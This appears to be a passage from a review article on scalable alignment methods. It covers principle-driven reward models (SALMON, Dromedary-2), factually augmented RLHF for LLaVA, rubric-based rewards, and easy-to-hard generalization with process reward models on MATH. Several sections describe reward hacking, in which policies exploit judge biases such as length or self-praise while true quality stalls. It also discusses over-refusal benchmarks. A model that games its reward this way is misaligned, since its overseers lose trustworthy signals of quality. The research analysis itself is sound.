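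People also contributed in ways that are harder to count. They read the policy's outputs, identified bad patterns and wrote rules against them. The prompts included 90,000 that real users had typed to ChatGPT, whereas the first Dromedary had generated its own. The sixth exemplar came from the Vicuna project's software. The stated total of 31 principles omits the rules against reward hacking and the ten principles used to label the reward model's data, although those ten overlap with the others.

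The experiment does support a narrower claim. Nobody had to compare Dromedary-2's own answers, and the researchers could correct its habits without commissioning new labels. The comparison with Meta's 1.4 million preferences is fair as a count of new annotations, since that figure also covers only those Meta collected for Llama 2 Chat. But the experiment began with 320,000 existing preferences, so it cannot justify the paper's definitive yes to the question of whether AI feedback can "fully replace" human feedback in aligning a model from scratch.

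### LLaVA-RLHF: giving the reward model facts

LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, often describes things that are not there, and a reward model built from it can miss the same mistakes. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues gave the reward model facts to check answers against. (The Shen in that short form is Sheng Shen; Yikang Shen is the sixth author.)

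The researchers paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences and asked workers to choose the answer with fewer false descriptions. They trained a reward model on these choices and gave it five human-written captions of the image, or written explanations of the correct answer. If the policy describes a rider on a parked motorcycle, the reward model can use the captions to detect the mistake. The researchers also penalized wrong answers to questions with a known answer. They penalized length too, unlike in SALMON, because longer answers contained more false descriptions.

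They tested the result on MMHal-Bench, 96 questions they designed to make LLaVA err. GPT-4 could not see the images, so it scored answers out of 6 by comparing them with a human-written answer and a list of objects in the picture. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.8 after ordinary RLHF, and 2.1 after RLHF with the added facts and penalties. Ordinary RLHF had raised its score on a general conversation test from 86.3 to 93.4, so the policy had learned to give answers the judge rated higher without becoming more accurate.

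The paper's headline gain of 60% is measured against other models. Better fine-tuning data accounts for most of the rise from the original LLaVA's score of 1.3 to 2.1. The experiment also changed the captions and the penalties together, so the effect of the captions alone is unknown. The researchers warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench.

### Do later reward models follow written principles?

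Work since 2025 supports SALMON's central idea, that a reward model can take its standards from text, but gives less support to SALMON's short, general list of rules. Sun and colleagues did not systematically test their reward model on unfamiliar principles. Yu, Zeng and colleagues also pointed out in *RewardAnything* (2025) that its weights and training data were kept private.

Yu and colleagues built such a test, RABench, from 50 principles on matters such as tone, structure and logic. Four leading language models ranked answers by how well they followed each principle, and two people checked every ranking. Conventional reward models agreed with these rankings on 63% to 71% of pairs. RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained by reinforcement learning on 150 different principles, reached 81.9%, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from. A reward model can therefore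 learn to follow unfamiliar rules. SALMON's reward model produces only a number, but reasoning in words before scoring seems to help, since RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 73.9% without that step.

When Yu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which they describe as similar to SALMON's approach, accuracy dropped to 62.3%, below that of the starting model. The similarity is loose, because their version learned to imitate written evaluations, while SALMON learned scores from pairs of answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how SALMON's own reward model would have done.

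The same paper offers better evidence on refusals than SALMON did. Yu and colleagues trained a model with 2,000 prompts and a single written principle, which asked for firm but gentle refusals of harmful requests and fewer refusals of safe ones. On XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests and still refused most unsafe ones. The training used no new human preferences, but it was not self-alignment, because the reward model had learned from the judgements of much stronger models.

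### General principles and specific criteria

SALMON draws its principles at random, which Sun and colleagues listed as a limitation because different tasks need different rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, studied how the choice of principles affects judgements in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o judged 76.1% correctly without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It reached 77.8% when given only those principles that had led to correct judgements. The filter relied on the known right answers, which accounts for some of this gain. But the researchers then trained a reward model to write suitable principles for each question, and it averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, against 67.5% for a version without principles.

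Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, went further and gave every prompt its own marking scheme, or rubric, of 7 to 20 criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe initial dose is about 150, and the rubric requires the answer to recommend that dose. A judge can check this without knowing any medicine. SALMON's rule that the AI must supply "reliable and factual information" leaves the judge to work out the dose.

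Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria, the variant closest to SALMON. On 1,000 health questions, a model trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote unaided raised this to 32.0%, and rubrics it wrote while seeing a reference answer raised it to 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). The health test uses rubrics, which gives this kind of training an advantage, but Gunjal and colleagues also found a smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions. The reference answers play much the same part as the captions in LLaVA-RLHF, improving the judge by supplying facts.

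### Reward hacking with rubrics

Written standards have an advantage over learned ones when the preference data is flawed. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers planted a bias in the preferences and found that the bias spread to policies trained with conventional reward models, while policies trained with rubrics stayed comparatively stable.

These reward models can still be hacked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. The biases include a preference for long answers and for answers that include claims about their own high quality. SALMON's researchers had encountered both in 2023.

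*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects the problem by scoring answers with both the judge used in training and a stronger one, and checking whether their scores diverge. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), that paper's remedy is to leave out a random subset of criteria at every training step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. SALMON's random draw of three principles works similarly, although Sun and colleagues introduced it for variety.

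A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the two models' answers without a rubric. Training had improved what the rubric listed at the expense of qualities it left out, such as precision, relevance and brevity. SALMON's remedy, which is to write another rule, can fix such a failure, but only after someone has read the answers and noticed it.

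## Using judges trained on easy problems to solve hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which people may be unable to notice a model's mistakes. They asked whether a model could improve on hard problems if people supervised it only on easy ones.

Their approach rests on the premise that judging a solution is easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes a minute. Long solutions also break down into smaller steps, such as rearranging an equation or converting units, and many of these steps also appear in easy problems. A reward model that has learned to spot bad steps in easy solutions may therefore spot them in hard ones. The premise doesn't always hold, because an argument with a subtle gap can be as hard to check as to write.

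### Reliable labels on easy tasks, or unreliable labels on hard ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had already proposed another way to study the same future problem. They used small models in place of human supervisors and fine-tuned much larger models on the small models' labels, including the mistakes. The larger models generally outperformed the small ones. When the researchers added a loss term that encouraged confident answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

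The supervisor in that experiment labels hard tasks and gets some of them wrong. Sun and colleagues assumed instead that reliable labels are available, but only up to a certain level of difficulty. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether people recognise when a task is beyond them. If they do, they can decline to label it, and the easy-to-hard setting applies. Otherwise they may guess and produce wrong labels like those Burns and colleagues simulated.

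The two problems overlap in practice. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post by one of the OpenAI researchers, describes using easy-to-hard generalization to train a model to tell the truth. The model learns from questions that people can answer and is meant to generalize to questions that they cannot.

### The experiment

MATH is a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and gave their models the questions, worked solutions and answers for these levels, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a base model for mathematics, and tested them on MATH500, a standard sample of 500 problems from all five levels. The reported percentages imply that 238 of these were easy and 262 hard.

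The worked solutions came from two datasets. In PRM800K, a base version of GPT-4 generated the solutions and people marked each step as right or wrong. In MetaMath, ChatGPT generated the solutions. The researchers took step labels for these from Math-Shepherd, which replaces human markers by having a model continue from each step many times and recording how often it reaches the known answer.

### From step scores to a chosen answer

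The researchers trained three kinds of reward model to judge solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, and is trained on labels made by comparing final answers with known ones. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. The third kind, which the paper introduces, is trained on both kinds of data and judges the steps and the final answer.

In a test of 7B judges trained with PRM800K, the process model classified 80% of steps correctly but only 64% of whole solutions. The outcome model classified 64% of steps and 72% of solutions correctly, and the combined model 80% of steps and 74% of solutions. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong examples, so guessing would score 50%.

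A judge of this quality makes plenty of mistakes, and it matters how one uses its scores. In best-of-$n$, the generator writes $n$ solutions and the one with the highest score wins. Here the researchers scored a solution by its weakest step. Weighted voting pools the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If the judge gives step $t$ of solution $i$ a probability $p_{i,t}$ of being correct, and $a_i$ is that solution's final answer, the chosen answer is

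$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\ \prod_t p_{i,t}.$$

Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, one step that looks badly wrong removes nearly all of a solution's weight.

One of the paper's examples is a level 5 problem about finding the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre at the same speed. The correct answer is 10 metres. The most common answer was 36, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units.

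| Answer | Solutions | Total weight | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (wrong) | 139 | 11.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 (correct) | 99 | 23.7 | 0.24 |

A plain majority vote picks 36, but the weighted vote picks 10. The judge can be wrong about some solutions, as long as it gives the correct ones more weight on average. A team from Carnegie Mellon University used weighted voting to come second in the AIMO Prize, a mathematics competition for AI models, according to AIhub's *CMU Math team's innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO prize* (2024).

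### What re-ranking added on hard problems

Before adding a judge, the researchers measured how well fine-tuning on easy problems works by itself. The 34b model scored 32.2% on MATH500 after training on the easy part of MetaMath, compared with 35.4% after training on all levels. With PRM800K as the training data, the gap was under one percentage point.

They then had each generator trained on easy problems write up to 1,024 solutions per problem, and compared a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by a judge also trained on easy problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 1,024 solutions. The first four rows use PRM800K and the combined reward model, and the last row uses MetaMath and a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

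| Generator | Judge | Hard, majority | Hard, weighted | Easy, majority | Easy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 7b | 19.2 | 24.1 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| 7b | 34b | 19.2 | 27.8 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| 34b | 7b | 26.4 | 30.7 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| 34b | 34b | 26.4 | 32.6 | 68.5 | 74.4 |
| 7b (MetaMath) | 7b | 22.3 | 23.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

With PRM800K, the judge added four to nine points on problems harder than any it had trained on. The paper's main result is that the 34b pair solved 52.5% of all 500 problems. With 256 solutions per problem, the same pair scored 51.0%, while a 34b generator trained on all five levels reached 46.4% by majority vote. A judge at least as large as the generator also saved computation, because a weighted vote over 64 solutions to the hard problems did at least as well as a majority vote over 1,024.

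Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge helps more on harder problems. This is true relative to the starting score, but the gains in percentage points were about the same on easy and hard problems. That is still a good result for a judge with no training on hard problems, and it suggests that most of its skill carried over. The re-ranking tests include no judge trained on all five levels, so they can't show how much skill was lost.

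The last row is much less encouraging. With automatic step labels, the gain on hard problems was about one point, and in a second test a combined reward model gained nothing. The good results therefore depend on PRM800K, one of the most laborious datasets in the field. According to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), it contains 800,000 human step labels for 12,000 problems. Sun and colleagues used only the easy portion, so they needed no human supervision on the hard problems, but they still relied on laborious human labeling of the easy ones.

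Best-of-$n$ did worse than weighted voting. With 1,024 solutions, the 34b pair solved 27.0% of hard problems using best-of-$n$, hardly better than the majority vote. The more solutions a judge scores, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because the judge overrated it. This is reward hacking without any training, and voting reduces it by diluting the judge's errors.

A selection method can find a correct solution only if the generator produced one. For many level 5 problems, the generator produced none, even in a large number of attempts.

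### The coding test

A smaller experiment used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The researchers trained generators and outcome reward models on introductory problems, then tested them on 100 introductory, 300 interview-level and 100 competition-level problems. When the reward model chose the best of 16 programs, the 34b model solved 10.7% of interview problems, up from 3.3% with a single sampled program. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so selection by the reward model gave about half of the possible improvement. On competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three, too few to support a conclusion.

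### Where the reinforcement-learning gain lies

Re-ranking requires generating many solutions for each question. Sun and colleagues therefore also used the judge's scores as a reward to train the 7B generator, aiming to improve its single-attempt answers. Their best MetaMath model scored 34.0% on MATH500, one point above the previous best reinforcement learning result, which had used supervision at all difficulty levels.

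The improvement was uneven, which the overall score doesn't show. The MetaMath results below are converted into numbers of problems. PPO and DPO are training algorithms. PPO updates the model on new solutions it generates during training, while DPO learns from pairs of better and worse solutions.

| Training after fine-tuning on easy problems | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Overall |
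|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy questions, known answers only | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
| PPO on all questions, easy answers and judge | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| DPO on easy questions, easy answers and judge | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| DPO on all questions, easy answers and judge | 118 | 28 | 29.2% |
| PPO on all questions, all answers known | 121 | 35 | 31.2% |

The best model solved 23 more easy problems than the fine-tuned one but only 3 more hard ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper elsewhere gives the fine-tuned model's overall score as 30.0%, which would make the gain on easy problems smaller. The method was meant to help where human supervision is unavailable, but nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems, where the model already had human-supervised solutions and known answers.

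The other rows cast doubt on whether the judge's scores on hard questions helped. DPO reached 34.0% without training on any hard questions. When the researchers added hard questions scored by the judge, the DPO model solved 11 fewer hard problems than it had before any reinforcement learning. Adding these questions helped PPO slightly. The pattern was similar with PRM800K. The best PPO run solved 41 more easy problems and 7 more hard ones, but PPO on easy questions alone had already gained 5 hard ones.

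Training on easy problems also beat training with known answers to problems of every difficulty, which the paper presents as a striking finding. But PPO training with every answer available left the model solving fewer hard problems than before, so that run was probably a poor measure of what full supervision can achieve.

Re-ranking is better evidence for the paper's main idea than reinforcement learning is. Weighted and majority voting use the same generator, so any difference between their results must come from the judge. With PRM800K and a judge the same size as the generator, the difference was about 13 hard problems for the 7b model and 16 for the 34b. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores were combined with known answers to easy questions. The researchers also used accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels to decide when to stop training, so some information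 about hard answers entered the process.

### How close is this to supervising superhuman work?

Sun and colleagues liken their hard problems to unsolved ones such as the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, but their experiment tested a far smaller step beyond the supervised range. Level 4 comes directly after level 3, and people had already solved every problem in the test. Using solved problems was hard to avoid because the researchers needed known answers to measure success.

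Some of the supervision on easy problems came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which wrote the solutions used in place of human demonstrations and were both much stronger than Llemma. Llemma had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text before the experiment, much of it presumably harder than level 3. The restriction to easy problems applied only to the later training.

Mathematics also suits the method unusually well because a program can check that two solutions both end in 10 and add up their votes. Essays on whether a city should build a tram line don't have a final answer that a program could match in this way.

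### Is easy training data enough without a judge?

Peter Hase and colleagues found that a much simpler approach, training models on easy questions, often works for hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), they tested this with open models of up to 70 billion parameters on topics ranging from third-grade science to university-level science and engineering, measuring difficulty in seven ways, including school grade. The models often generalized well, in some cases matching models trained on the hard questions. Because hard data is also noisier and more expensive to collect, easy data can be the better choice even for someone who cares mainly about hard questions. According to *Paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the findings suggest that scalable oversight may be easier than expected.

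Sun and colleagues point out that this evidence comes largely from multiple-choice tests, and that MATH is more demanding. But their results partly support it. The 7b model trained on easy MetaMath problems solved 39 of the 262 hard test problems, compared with 36 for the version trained on all levels and 40 for the one trained only on hard problems. At that size, leaving out the hard solutions barely lowered the generator's score on hard problems, so the judge had little loss to make up for when it improved the generator.

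Later evidence is less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) ranks questions by their difficulty for models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers difficulty from which test-takers answer each question correctly. Training helped most when the training and test questions were similarly difficult, and less as the gap widened. This pattern held across datasets, model families and model sizes. Comparing only neighbouring levels can hide the decline, a criticism that applies to a split between levels 3 and 4. However, the finding is about models that answer questions, and judges may generalize further.

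### Process reward models since 2024

DeepSeek's R1, an influential reasoning model of early 2025, did not use a process reward model, and its paper lists the approach among unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was right, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels would not scale. They also expected a learned judge to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have complicated the training process. R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. The developers still found process reward models good at re-ranking solutions, which fits the contrast in Sun and colleagues' results.

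In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team identified a weakness in automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's. A model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, so its chance of success after a step is a poor guide to whether the step was correct. Judges trained on such labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or a strong language model. This may be why re-ranking gained so little on MetaMath.

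Researchers have since tried to do without labels on problems of any difficulty. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. For a solution whose first error might be at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+},$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. If every step is correct, the first term drops out and the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. An error at step 3 has a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.58, while a solution with no error has 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.14. Step 3 is the likeliest place for the first mistake.

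The researchers scored several solutions together, which makes the model's judgements more reliable, and trained a process reward model to find the error positions with the highest joint score. They had to correct the joint score because it could become very high when every solution received the same label, regardless of where the errors were. When the reward model re-ranked 256 solutions from a small Llama model, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points. It was also less prone to reward hacking than a judge trained on correct labels, though it did not eliminate the problem.

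Rahman and colleagues used a larger language model to check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, a judge trained on these labels scored 67.5, compared with 66.4 for one whose labels came from a checker that was given the right answer. Having the answer seems to have made the checker less accurate, because it tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right. In reinforcement learning, a version of the judge that explains its verdicts raised a 7B model's average on six mathematics tests to 47.4%, while rewards based on correct answers raised it to 43.9%. This is much better evidence for judge-based training than the three additional hard problems solved in 2024. However, the training problems were of mixed difficulty, so the result does not test easy-to-hard generalization.

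The same 7B model scored 85.4% on MATH500, and Rahman and colleagues list 90.6% for QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from 2024. Current models far exceed the 34.0% and 52.5% that Sun and colleagues reported. The problems that counted as hard in that experiment are now routine, so anyone repeating it would need much harder ones.

Most of this progress has come in fields where a program can check the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, finds that reliable rewards remain hard to obtain for open-ended tasks and long agent tasks. It also warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Taking the majority verdict from sixteen checks by one model can correct occasional errors, but not a misunderstanding of the problem that the model repeats in every check.
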